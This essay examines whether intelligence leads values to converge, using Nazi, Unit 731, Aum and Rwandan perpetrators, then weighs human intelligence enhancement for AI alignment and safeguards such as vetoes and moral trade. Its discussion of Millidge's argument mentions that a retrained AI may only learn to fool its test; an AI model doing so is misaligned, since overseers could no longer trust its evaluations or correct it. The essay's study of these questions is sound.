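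Ohlendorf defended killing children by telling the court that those whose parents had been killed would grow up to be as dangerous to Germany as their parents. He may have been right that orphans would be hostile to the people who murdered their families. He killed the parents partly because of false beliefs about them, but once they were dead, anticipating their children's hostility gave him a further reason to kill.

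The researchers in Unit 731 experimented on prisoners because they believed, correctly, that a prisoner's body would react to plague or frostbite as a Japanese soldier's would. If they thought the prisoners' lives were worth less, that judgement could not have rested on any biological difference that mattered to the experiments. Learning more biology could only have confirmed how similar the prisoners were to them.

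Ambition could also make a person's beliefs almost irrelevant. *Alexander Arndt on Generation des Unbedingten* (2007) describes a group of extreme right-wing students in Leipzig who still opposed the Nazis in 1933. Jobs were scarce, even for the best graduates, and some members of the group later made careers in the RSHA. Doctors had similar incentives and could act on them without holding any false beliefs. The 1933 census counted more than a tenth of German physicians as Jewish, and the Nazi Party promised to remove them from the profession, which meant more patients and posts for the remaining doctors.

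Obedience is a more disputed explanation. The philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations for the RSHA, as an official who never thought about what he was doing. If she was right, more thought might have made a difference. The historian Lozowick argues that the evidence about Eichmann's department does not fit her account. A review of Wildt's book, *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, likewise concludes that the leaders of the RSHA chose their ideology and deliberately devoted their careers to it, which means they had thought about their values and acted on them.

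A false belief may survive the evidence against it. Hans Rössner, who had a doctorate in German literature, worked at the RSHA on removing Jewish influence from German culture. After the war, he became a senior editor at the firm that published Hannah Arendt, who never learned about his past. Arndt thinks he probably admired her mind sincerely. Yet he kept trying to remove references to her Jewishness from her books, and five weeks after she died, he decided not to reprint her book about Eichmann. Working with a brilliant Jewish philosopher for decades had apparently not changed what he wanted German culture to be.

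Aum is the most promising case for the argument from factual mistakes. If Asahara was wrong about rebirth, killing people did not help them, and a follower who killed only out of concern for them would have had no reason to do it. Hayashi confessed after his arrest and turned against the cult. But the arrest also removed him from Asahara's influence, and his confession helped him avoid a death sentence, so it is difficult to tell how much of the change came from learning something.

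### Why so many perpetrators had degrees

These cases show that intelligence and education do not guarantee decency, but not that educated people are worse than others. Governments fill senior posts mostly with educated people, so most of the people who plan a government's crimes will be educated.

Suppose a country has 30,000 graduates and 970,000 other adults. Its police force has 100 senior officers, of whom 90 are graduates. The government orders a massacre, and 60% of the graduate officers and 90% of the others obey.

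| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| Senior police officers | 90 | 10 |
| Officers who obey | 54 | 9 |
| Share of officers who obey | 60% | 90% |

Graduates make up 86% of the perpetrators, even though they were more likely than other adults to refuse. They were almost 200 times as likely as other adults to take part, because education was the way to get the job. To find out how education affects people's values, a historian needs the last row of the table, which can't be worked out from a list of perpetrators because the list leaves out those who refused.

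Wildt's sample has this limitation because it consists of people who held senior posts in the RSHA. Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann, for example, were respected doctors with good incomes who gave up their practices to join the SS. We can learn little from them about doctors who would never have applied. Ziegler (1990) found in *Nazi Germany's New Aristocracy* that the SS as a whole recruited far more widely before the war, and that its officers included former gardeners, mechanics and office clerks as well as university graduates.

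Nazi Party membership is better evidence, because holding a medical post did not automatically make a doctor a member. By 1945, between 50% and 65% of German physicians had joined, a much higher proportion than in any other academic profession. Medical education did not protect them from Nazism. But doctors had much to gain from the removal of their Jewish colleagues, so the figure is weak evidence that medical knowledge itself attracted them to the party.

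### Killers and rescuers

The Rwandan genocide allows a fairer comparison because ordinary people did much of the killing. In 1994, extremists in the government and army organised the murder of at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 men who had confessed to taking part. Most were farmers, and they had about as much education as other Hutu men. Straus estimated that one in six or seven adult Hutu men took part. The interviewees' most common reasons were fear during the civil war and pressure from other Hutu, and relatively few said they had hated Tutsi beforehand.

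Men who have confessed to a crime may prefer to blame fear or pressure, and the sample left out organisers who had fled or denied everything. But the political scientist Omar McDoom found a similar pattern with different evidence. In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (2013), he mapped where people in one community lived and found that those who lived with or near participants were more likely to take part themselves.

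Education seems to have had much more effect on who gave the instructions than on who was willing to kill. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian with a doctorate from Paris, helped found the radio station that urged Hutu to kill Tutsi. A farmer with a few years of school could join a group that killed his neighbours, but he could hardly have run a radio station.

Rescuers don't stand out for their education either. In *When Light Pierced the Darkness* (1986), the sociologist Nechama Tec studied 189 Poles who had helped Jews during the Holocaust, and found that neither class nor education predicted well who helped. Samuel and Pearl Oliner's larger study, *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), compared 406 rescuers with 126 non-rescuers, but it can't show whether education mattered, because the Oliners chose a comparison group with similar education to the rescuers. The sociologists Federico Varese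 and Meir Yaish analysed the same data in 2000 and found that people were much more likely to help if someone asked them to.

Education may still affect cruelty. Surveys find a small negative correlation between ability and prejudice, but even if higher ability does reduce prejudice, that effect could easily disappear among people who face threats, rewards and orders. Education might also reduce hatred a little while making those who still hate far more capable of acting on it.

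### Had any of them really reflected?

A defender of convergence can reply that idealised reflection requires full information, no errors of reasoning and ample time, and that these people had none of the three. The leaders of the RSHA grew up during a war and an economic collapse, and hardly ever had to listen to their victims. Aum's scientists lived in a closed group under a leader who controlled what they heard.

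The reply is correct, but it also weakens the case for convergence. People who campaigned against slavery were not ideal reasoners either. If the atrocities of imperfect people aren't evidence of where ideal reflection leads, then neither are their moral achievements, and the historical argument for convergence loses its evidence. A defender of convergence can't attribute the abolition of slavery to reflection and dismiss Wannsee because the participants had not reflected enough, unless there is some way to measure how well each group reasoned without looking at its conclusions.

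If ideal reflection would make people decent, then partial progress towards it should usually help. People who know more, reason better or have more time to think should behave somewhat better than others in the same position. This more modest claim can be tested. Researchers could compare officials who received the same order and faced the same penalties, and see whether the better informed were more likely to refuse. They could also check whether perpetrators changed their minds once they had learned the truth and had nothing to gain from the regime. If well-informed officials refused no more often, and decades of safety and information changed hardly anyone, that would count against the claim.

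The available evidence is discouraging but weak. According to Arndt, Wildt concluded that the RSHA men who resumed ordinary careers in West Germany did not become democrats. They stopped killing because they no longer had an institution that let them do it. However, a man who has murdered thousands has a powerful reason not to admit that he was wrong, which could keep him from ever reflecting honestly. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal might remove that obstacle, but only if the man wished to see the truth about himself, and Ohlendorf was still defending the murders at his trial.

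If they fully understood what they had done, some perpetrators might change their values and others might feel no regret. Ohlendorf resembles Gibbard's coherent Caligula in some ways, but he held false beliefs and needed to justify himself, so he is a poor example of someone who reasoned perfectly and still chose cruelty. No historical example can show whether such a person is possible.

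## How far could people made much more intelligent be trusted if values diverge?

Some researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence, then make some humans much more intelligent, and then give them decades to work out how to align AI. These people would be more capable than almost anyone in history, and the problem they worked on could decide whether humanity survives. If greater intelligence does not bring people's values together, the plan's safety depends on what these particular people come to want and how much everyone else lets them decide.

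### The case for smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether a proposed solution would work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they could turn lead into gold. The alchemists' mistakes didn't wipe out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence would. They want people a step or two beyond Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Such people might notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the plan may fail and recommend trying others too.

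According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that nobody alive is clever enough to solve the problem. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than wounding one. He also argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, making them more intelligent should, because the present level is unlikely to happen to be the safest. This is a reasonable argument for making everyone somewhat more intelligent, but a weaker one for greatly enhancing a small group, because it ignores the risks that come from the gap between that group and everyone else.

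In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims to produce many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He prefers to select or edit genes before birth, so these people would have to grow up before they could do research. An *FAQ* on this approach says it is "almost totally useless" if AI with general human abilities arrives within 15 years. The plan therefore needs AI development to halt for several decades. No government has imposed such a halt, but on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

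Enhanced people might also choose to make AI more powerful instead of working on alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen looks for ways his own plan could backfire, though he does not believe all of them. Research on making AI more powerful pays well and gives quick feedback. Alignment research gives little feedback, because its hardest problems appear only in systems that do not exist yet. Enhanced people might therefore speed up the first kind of research more than the second. A halt to AI development would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a theorist can work on new designs with an ordinary computer. One reader commented that hardly any of today's most intelligent people are trying to reduce the risk from AI.

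### Two kinds of distance

Enhanced people could come to disagree with one another about values, move away from the values of everyone else, or both.

| | Values within the ordinary range | Values far outside the ordinary range |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree with one another** | They want what many other people want and can work together easily. | They can work together easily, and nobody of equal ability opposes them. |
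| **They disagree with one another** | They argue much as people do now, and most people can find an ally among them. | They may hold one another back, or fight at everyone else's expense. |

Suppose 25 enhanced people start with the same values as everyone else, and each person's values then shift by 10 units. If the shifts are in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and the group's average is typically only 2 units from the start. A vote among them might then produce fairly ordinary decisions. If the shifts are all in the same direction, the average moves the full 10 units, and a vote gives no protection against the change.

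The most dangerous case may therefore be one in which enhanced people agree with one another but hold values far from everyone else's. The only people able to find the flaw in a plan would be the ones who wanted it to succeed. In Benson-Tilsen's account of how this could happen, the first enhanced people might form a close community, pick up the same mistakes and stop checking one another's reasoning. They might then persuade a public that trusts them too much. He points out that large moral majorities usually restrain people who break their rules, but a minority with sole use of a powerful technology might escape this. This is one reason he wants enhancement to be available to everyone.

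Outsiders might also mistake agreement for proof. If five experts each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all learned the answer from the same teacher, that chance could be 10%.

A moral realist can object that the enhanced people may have discovered moral truths that others have missed, so opposing them would be a mistake. But people whose values had merely drifted would also agree among themselves, and might be just as sure that others would understand if they were cleverer. If the enhanced people wanted something that was very hard to explain to ordinary people, which Yudkowsky calls a long-distance volition, ordinary people would have no good way to tell whether those values came from discovery or drift.

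Disagreement among enhanced people is not always safer than agreement. A war between equally intelligent factions could kill more people than a small mistake that nobody opposed. Rivalry protects ordinary people only if at least one powerful faction cares about them or needs their help.

### Harder to align than an AI?

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. He imagines a far larger programme than Yudkowsky and Soares do. A trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million enhanced children a year at $100,000 each. Their IQs might reach 300 or more. He expects the programme to take at least 40 to 50 years to have its full effect, after which society would soon depend on these people's decisions.

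Millidge thinks human motives are a bad starting point. People want power and status, clever people can hide their intentions, and power often makes people worse. Developers can also do things with an AI that nobody can do with a person. They can monitor much of its reasoning without it noticing and control what it learns from. If it behaves badly, they can return to an earlier version and train it differently. Once they have a version that behaves well, they can copy it exactly, whereas every enhanced child would be a different person.

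Parents could select genes for kindness as well as intelligence, but researchers would have to identify those genes by studying ordinary people, and the results might not hold for people far outside the normal range. Testing a choice would take about twenty years, because the child would have to grow up. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of one generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Developers can switch off or retrain an AI, but doing anything similar to people would be monstrous.

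Millidge makes a strong case that enhanced people would be harder to monitor and correct than AIs. Whether they would be more dangerous also depends on what they want to begin with. Someone who loves their unenhanced parents, for example, has a reason not to wipe out humanity even if nobody is monitoring them. Correcting an AI can also fail, because a developer has to notice that something has gone wrong before restoring an earlier copy, and Millidge accepts that a retrained AI may only have learned to fool the test.

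Millidge replies that AI can start close to human values too. The values people most want an AI to have, such as fairness and cooperation, are largely cultural, and language models learn them from text. But an AI could understand a value perfectly and not act on it, as people sometimes do. Whether AI or people made much more intelligent would be harder to align therefore depends partly on how reliably training gives an AI the motive to act on the values it understands, and Millidge's list of controls doesn't settle that.

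He also argues that being human does not protect people from value drift, meaning changes in their final values that their earlier selves would not endorse. Most past societies would consider today's values a disaster. Someone could declare that whatever enhanced humans come to value must be right, but could just as easily say the same about AI.

### Small differences and great power

Yudkowsky has long warned that an AI with slightly wrong values could produce a worthless future if it were powerful enough. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same warning would not apply to humans.

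Suppose Ana thinks a good life needs both happiness and freedom, and multiplies the two to score a life. Ben counts only happiness. Ending a famine raises people's happiness from 4 to 6 and their freedom from 5 to 6. Ana's score rises from 20 to 36 and Ben's from 4 to 6, so both support it. With unlimited power, Ben might put everyone into a permanent, pleasant dream with happiness at 100 and freedom at 0, which he would score at 100 and Ana at 0. Ordinary choices would hardly have revealed this difference.

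Hedonists and people who value satisfied preferences could diverge in this way, and so could different kinds of utilitarian. With complete control of the future, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

People who expect values to converge can say that reflection would settle such differences, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he doubts that values are as fragile as the warning assumes, and he thinks many people would use absolute power far better than a machine that wants only paperclips.

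Carlsmith suggests treating this partly as a problem of the balance of power. People with different values can live together now partly because no one person has power over everything. One reader added that if powerful agents with different values always made things worse, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong. But children gain power slowly and depend on other people for most of it, while enhanced people who could outthink everyone else might not depend on them for long.

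### Altruistic at the start, and enhanced slowly

Yudkowsky and Soares expect these problems to be tractable if the people are "visibly altruistic and charitable" at the start, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They also propose much less enhancement than Millidge imagines. The enhanced researchers would have essentially the same emotions and brain structure as everyone else, and would only need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not to become one. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it reasonable to worry about a power grab.

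This answers much of Millidge's argument, because an IQ of 300 would take people much further from anything psychologists have studied. But Benson-Tilsen's favourite method is hard to combine with the first condition, because nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. Adults have a record to examine, but he estimates that editing genes in their brains could add at most two or three standard deviations, and it may damage DNA. If that gain added to existing ability, someone with an IQ of 160 could reach 190 or 205. That might be enough for the plan, but nobody has shown that the gains would add up this way.

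Screening adults would also be imperfect. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, of whom 200 are deeply altruistic, 20 are manipulators who can imitate altruism, and 780 are neither. The screening accepts 80% of the altruists, 80% of the manipulators and 5% of the rest.

| | Volunteers | Accepted | Share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 200 | 160 | 74% |
| Manipulators | 20 | 16 | 7% |
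| Others | 780 | 39 | 18% |

The screening greatly improves the group but raises the share of manipulators from 2% to 7%. Benson-Tilsen thinks that limiting enhancement to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. After many people had been enhanced, an institution might still choose altruistic ones to work on alignment, but brilliant people with other aims would remain outside it.

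Even sincere altruists' values could change as they became more intelligent. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey of methods for increasing human intelligence objected that the hard part of alignment, for humans as much as for machines, is keeping a mind's preferences the same while its intelligence grows. Benson-Tilsen thinks values are much more likely to drift if scientists copy a brain into a computer, because they might fail to reproduce the older brain structures that matter most for emotion and motivation.

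Slow enhancement gives other people time to notice a change, but it does not necessarily make the total change smaller. Suppose each of ten stages reduces a woman's remaining concern for unenhanced people by 10%. At each stage, she thinks the loss is minor and approves the next step. After the tenth, her concern is at 35% of its original strength. She would have been horrified by this result when she volunteered, but nobody asked her to approve the whole change at once. Slow enhancement protects people only if someone keeps comparing her values with the ones she started with and has the power to stop the process.

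People with similar brains may still end up with different values, especially if moral reflection is partly a random walk. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions make it likely that enhanced people would start with values close to everyone else's, but give much less reason to expect those values to stay close.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a more hopeful essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can observe their own thoughts and motives, and that those who got better at this could steer their own values. For example, someone who noticed they were losing sympathy for outsiders could deliberately correct it. The essay concedes that ordinary people's values are unstable when they suddenly gain power, but attributes this partly to how few people try to keep their values stable.

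Self-knowledge could help someone keep their old values, but it would be just as useful to someone who had come to see those values as childish and wanted to be rid of them. A commenter on the essay warned that general kindness could turn into a wish to replace existing people with happier new ones, and suggested looking for people who had kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. A promise to protect the people alive today is more specific than kindness, but it protects them only if the enhanced person still cares about keeping promises.

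### How much trust each task needs

The less other people can check enhanced researchers' work, the more they have to rely on the researchers' honesty and values. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct, so it doesn't matter whether the person who found the answer is kind or cruel.

| Task | How others could check it | What the researchers must share with everyone else |
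|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Follow each step, by hand or by computer | Hardly anything |
| Build a tool that detects deception by AI | Try it on AI systems with known faults | Enough honesty not to hide a flaw that tests would miss |
| Judge whether a superintelligence will be safe | No complete test is possible before someone builds it | Honesty, and concern for everyone at risk |
| Choose what a superintelligence should aim for | No experiment can settle it | Similar final values, or a firm wish to serve other people's |

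Even a correct proof can mislead people. Suppose enhanced researchers prove that a machine will never cause harm, as they define it. Others can check every step, but if the definition leaves out the loss of freedom, the machine could imprison everyone without contradicting the proof. Ordinary people would need to understand the definition as well as the logic.

Alignment probably includes some of the tasks that need the most trust. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers because they think today's researchers cannot recognise a good solution. If they are right, ordinary people will not be able to check the most important judgement, which is whether a solution is good. Enhanced researchers might reduce this problem by breaking a solution into parts that others can understand, since many physicists can follow Einstein's theory even though they could never have invented it. Nobody knows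 how much of alignment they could explain this way.

Self-interest could make up for some differences in values. An enhanced researcher who cared about nobody else would still not want a superintelligence to kill them, so they would have a reason to get the safety work right. But they would have no such reason to share control of a safe superintelligence, and if they knew how to make an AI reliably follow anyone's wishes, they could make it follow only their own.

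The researchers could instead build an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition. They would then have less need to share everyone's final values, and would avoid the rule by a chosen few that Yudkowsky rejected in 2004. But they would still have to decide how to extrapolate people's wishes and how to combine them. If different methods gave different answers, the researchers' choice of method could determine humanity's future, and ordinary people might not understand that choice well enough to object.

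## How could human enhancement stay safe if enhanced people disagree?

People who cannot judge enhanced researchers' conclusions can still decide how an enhancement programme runs. The programme could fail in three ways. Enhanced people might disagree openly and fight over what to do. One enhanced person might hide their goals until nobody can stop them. Or enhanced people's values might all shift in the same direction, away from everyone else's, so that nobody inside the programme objects.

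The table rates five safeguards against these failures. The ratings are based on argument and on evidence about ordinary people, because nobody has yet run such a programme.

| Safeguard | Open disagreement | Hidden disagreement | Joint movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps with pauses | Reveals it early | Weak, because people can fake their answers | Good, if outsiders hold a record of the original values |
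| Moral enhancement | May soften it | Good, if it really changes motives | Could cause it |
| Many people of varied background | Makes it more likely | Gives a plotter more rivals | Helps only if their values shift in different directions |
| Narrow mandates and vetoes | Settles who decides | Limits the damage | Good, while outsiders understand what they approve |
| Leaving disputed questions open | Good | Weak | Useless if only enhanced people count |

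### Small steps and pauses

If enhancement happens in small steps, other people can check after each one whether the person's values have changed. They should compare the person with a record from before the first step, because small losses can add up unnoticed. For example, a test might detect only a fall of 20% or more. If each step caused a 10% loss, comparing each stage with the previous one would never detect it, but comparing with the original record would detect it after the third step.

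Outsiders need to keep this record, because people can overlook reversals in their own stated opinions. In a 2012 experiment, psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people how much they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements on the form. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

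Pauses protect much less against a volunteer who lies. An enhanced volunteer who remembers their first answers can repeat them, and a clever one may recognise a test disguised as an ordinary situation.

Detecting a change is also little use if nobody can reverse it. One commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a mind that modifies itself should keep an earlier version of itself with the power to undo the change. That might work for a mind running on a computer, but a living brain has no earlier copy. The commenter adds that the checks will become a formality unless some version of the person can rewrite them. But then a person whose values have drifted could rewrite them too.

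The main drawback is the time required. If enhancement happens before birth, each pause lasts about twenty years, so ten steps would take two centuries. Any halt to AI development would have to last as long.

### Making people kinder as well as cleverer

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it would be dangerous to make people more intelligent without also making them more moral. Science keeps making it easier for a few people to kill many, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. The chance that at least one person would do it is 0.1% if 1,000 people have the means, and 63% if a million do.

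Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They thought there would be strong reasons to make safe treatments compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

John Harris, a philosopher who supports cognitive enhancement, replied that better reasoning is the main way to improve people morally. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs, which education and clear thinking can correct. He also argued that a moral life often needs the same traits that lead people to do wrong, such as anger, which can make someone start a fight or stand up to a bully. And if a treatment made it impossible to do wrong, he argued, people would lose a valuable freedom and deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu answered that a stronger wish to help others doesn't take away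 anyone's freedom, since naturally kind people are as free as anyone else.

Harris's view depends on a form of convergence for which there is little evidence. People with higher cognitive ability are slightly less prejudiced on average, but ethics professors behave much like their colleagues, and scientific training did not stop the researchers in Unit 731 from performing lethal experiments on prisoners. Better reasoning can correct someone's false beliefs about a victim without making them care about the victim.

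The evidence that drugs can improve people's morals is no better. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that increases the effects of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, which a utilitarian would consider a change for the worse. In 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that the hormone oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group more. A much larger replication in 2020 failed to reproduce an earlier finding that oxytocin makes people more trusting.

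Even a treatment that made people morally better would leave plenty of open disagreement, since two very kind people can disagree about eating meat. It would help most with someone inclined to plot against others, if it changed what that person wanted. But giving everyone the same treatment would shift all their values in the same direction. If its designers confused goodness with obedience, there might be no enhanced people inclined to point out the mistake.

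### More people from more places

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends enhancing a cohort, because quirks or loneliness could lead a single superintelligent person in a strange direction. A larger group is also harder for one faction to capture, since others of equal ability might recognise a plot.

Variety protects the group only against changes that affect its members differently. Suppose each person's values typically shift by 10 units. Unrelated shifts would mostly cancel out in the group's average, but if everyone had the same treatment, the correlation between any two people's shifts might be 0.25. The average for n people would then typically shift by 10 × √(0.25 + 0.75/n) units, which is 5.3 for 25 people and 5.0 for 10,000. Using different methods of enhancement and choosing people with different upbringings would help more than adding people, because it would lower the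 correlation.

More people also means more possible conflicts. Five people form 10 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. If each pair has a one in a thousand chance of a serious conflict in a given year, the chance of at least one conflict rises from 1% to 99%. Most of these conflicts would do less damage, because two people in a group of 100 probably control less of what matters than two in a group of five. But having less control doesn't limit the damage if one person can build a weapon alone, as Persson and Savulescu feared. A large group is safest when doing great harm requires many people to cooperate.

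### Mandates and vetoes

Some safeguards don't require anyone to agree about values. A narrow mandate might let enhanced researchers study how to make an AI safe but not decide what the AI should do. Divided authority gives research, testing and the final decision to different people. A veto lets representatives of unenhanced people stop a project. It still works if the values of all the enhanced people have changed in the same way, because the people who hold the veto haven't gone through that change.

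People can use a veto well only if they understand what they are approving. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner, and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers had better information than the regulators, but were not far more intelligent. Enhanced researchers would have both advantages, and could probably argue more persuasively for approval.

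Vetoes can also prevent useful action. From 1652, a single member of the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers later bribed members to do this, which helped keep the country too weak to defend itself. A large body that needed a majority to block a project would be harder to bribe. But blocking a project is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If another country were about to finish a dangerous superintelligence, vetoing the only defence against it could be disastrous.

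Unenhanced people might also use their power unfairly. According to Forethought's essay, majority rule lets people ban activities they don't especially value, even if a minority values them highly. A veto over research is easier to defend than a veto over how enhanced people live.

### Leaving disputed questions open

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and keep options open where they don't. A council of enhanced people could follow a similar rule. It might cure diseases that everyone wants cured but leave religion and family life alone. The rule is a good response to open disagreement because no faction would need to defeat the others.

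The council would have to count everyone's wishes, because if it consulted only its own members and their values had drifted together, the drift would look just like agreement. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, the council also could not inspect people's minds, so a member might endorse the shared plan while preparing a different one.

Leaving a question open can also favour one side. If people disagree about whether anyone may create minds that suffer, doing nothing lets those who want to create them go ahead. Yudkowsky would take into account how strongly people feel. He thinks even a small group that strongly opposed hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from it in a world with superintelligence. He also accepts that some choices need a compromise. If two people must share one kind of juice and there is none that both like, he would look for juices that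 one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and use something like a coin toss to decide who gets their way.

### Trading between moral views

People who disagree can do better than toss a coin if they care about different things. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better, though neither has persuaded the other.

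Even direct opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their donations largely cancel out. Both would prefer to send the whole $2,000 to a charity they both support.

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the distant future. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Each would get nearly everything it wants. The groups could agree to this split through trade if, for example, the first cared most about having resources soon and close to home, and the utilitarians were happy to wait and travel.

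This works because the first group needs only a small share of the universe. If both groups wanted to fill every galaxy, but with different things, an even split would give each only half of what it wanted. They might still find something that satisfies both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings who were both blissful and wise. But similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who want to devote all their resources to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

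Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a very good future, but only under demanding conditions. At least a small minority must hold the right values and be willing to act on them. Power must be spread widely enough for these people to have something to bargain with. The best futures must still be possible when the bargaining starts, and people must be able to enforce their agreements. They suggest that superintelligent AI could enforce contracts almost perfectly and find deals that people would miss.

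Ord explains why trust is such an obstacle today. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really given up meat, so she could ask him to deposit money that he loses if he cheats. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which is much harder because Paul may not know himself. Someone could even start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

There is also little experience to learn from. During the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who agreed to vote for each other's preferred candidates. A later site, Repledge, planned to cancel out donations to opposing parties and send the money to charities, but closed before anyone could do this.

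### Working out what one wants

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that people can have more to trade once they understand their own values better. They begin with one person. Suppose Ana values an option at 5 because she hasn't yet distinguished two versions of it. On reflection, she finds that one is worth 3 to her and the other 7, and chooses the second. Before reflecting, she had no reason to expect the option to turn out better or worse than 5 on average, but she gains because she can now pick the better version.

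London and Mohseni imagine a tree specialist and a baker who both want a rare orange they have found. If they cut it in half, each gets half of what they want. Then they realise that the tree specialist wants only the seeds and the baker wants only the rind, so both can have everything they want. Dividing the orange this way also helps if each of them wants some of both parts. If the tree specialist puts 80% of the weight on the seeds and 20% on the rind, and the baker does the reverse, giving each the part they value more raises both their scores to 0.8, from the 0.5 they would get by cutting the orange in half.

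One theorem covers games in which one player's gain seems to be the other's loss. If a player distinguishes two versions of an action, both players may prefer the same version, and the best stable outcome improves on average. Another theorem concerns Nash bargaining, a standard model in which two people choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Under the theorem's assumptions, both can expect to gain from working out what they value, and they gain most when they turn out to value opposite things.

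Disagreement about what matters creates opportunities to bargain, which is good news for people whose values never converge. But the proof for bargaining relies on the claim that neither side's payoff can fall when more deals become possible. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that this isn't true of Nash bargaining in general. Suppose two people can have 0.75 each, and a new deal would give one 1 and the other 0.7. The product of their payoffs rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the Nash solution moves to the new deal and the second person loses. The theorem may well hold in the symmetrical cases it covers, but it does not guarantee that both sides gain in an unequal negotiation between enhanced and unenhanced people.

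The model also assumes that each person cares only about their own share, so the baker doesn't mind what happens to the seeds. But people's moral views often cover what others do with their shares too. If Ana thinks it is terrible to torture animals, she will not be content with a deal that lets Ben torture them on his side of the galaxy.

### When bargaining turns into threats

If Ana cares what Ben does with his share, Ben can gain by threatening to do something she hates. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless an animal lover hands over resources. Whether the animal lover gives in or refuses, they will probably think the world is worse than if the threat had never been possible.

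Threats can destroy much of the value that trade creates. On many moral views, terrible things count for more than equally intense good ones, and some may also take fewer resources to produce. If so, carrying out threats with even a small fraction of the universe's resources could cancel out most of the good in the rest. Even if no one ever carried out a threat, decent people might lose nearly everything by giving in, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

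The same technology could make both trades and threats more effective. If a machine can bind Paul to keep a promise, it can also bind someone to carry out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff. Working out one's values carries a similar risk, since a person who reveals exactly what they care about also shows an enemy what to attack. Moorhouse and MacAskill would make considerable sacrifices to prevent threats, but doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

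### A lottery that rewards cruelty

Some people might want to hurt others for its own sake, so their threats to do so would not be bluffs. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that the bargaining rule in CEV's parliament of delegates would give such people power. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* traces the idea of such a parliament to a 2006 suggestion by Nick Bostrom. It was originally a way for one person to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory was right. CEV's parliament would instead represent billions of real people, some of whom may have much crueller aims than any theory that person takes seriously.

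The delegates must bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although no draw takes place. This rule is meant to give minorities some influence, but it also determines what everyone expects to happen if they fail to agree.

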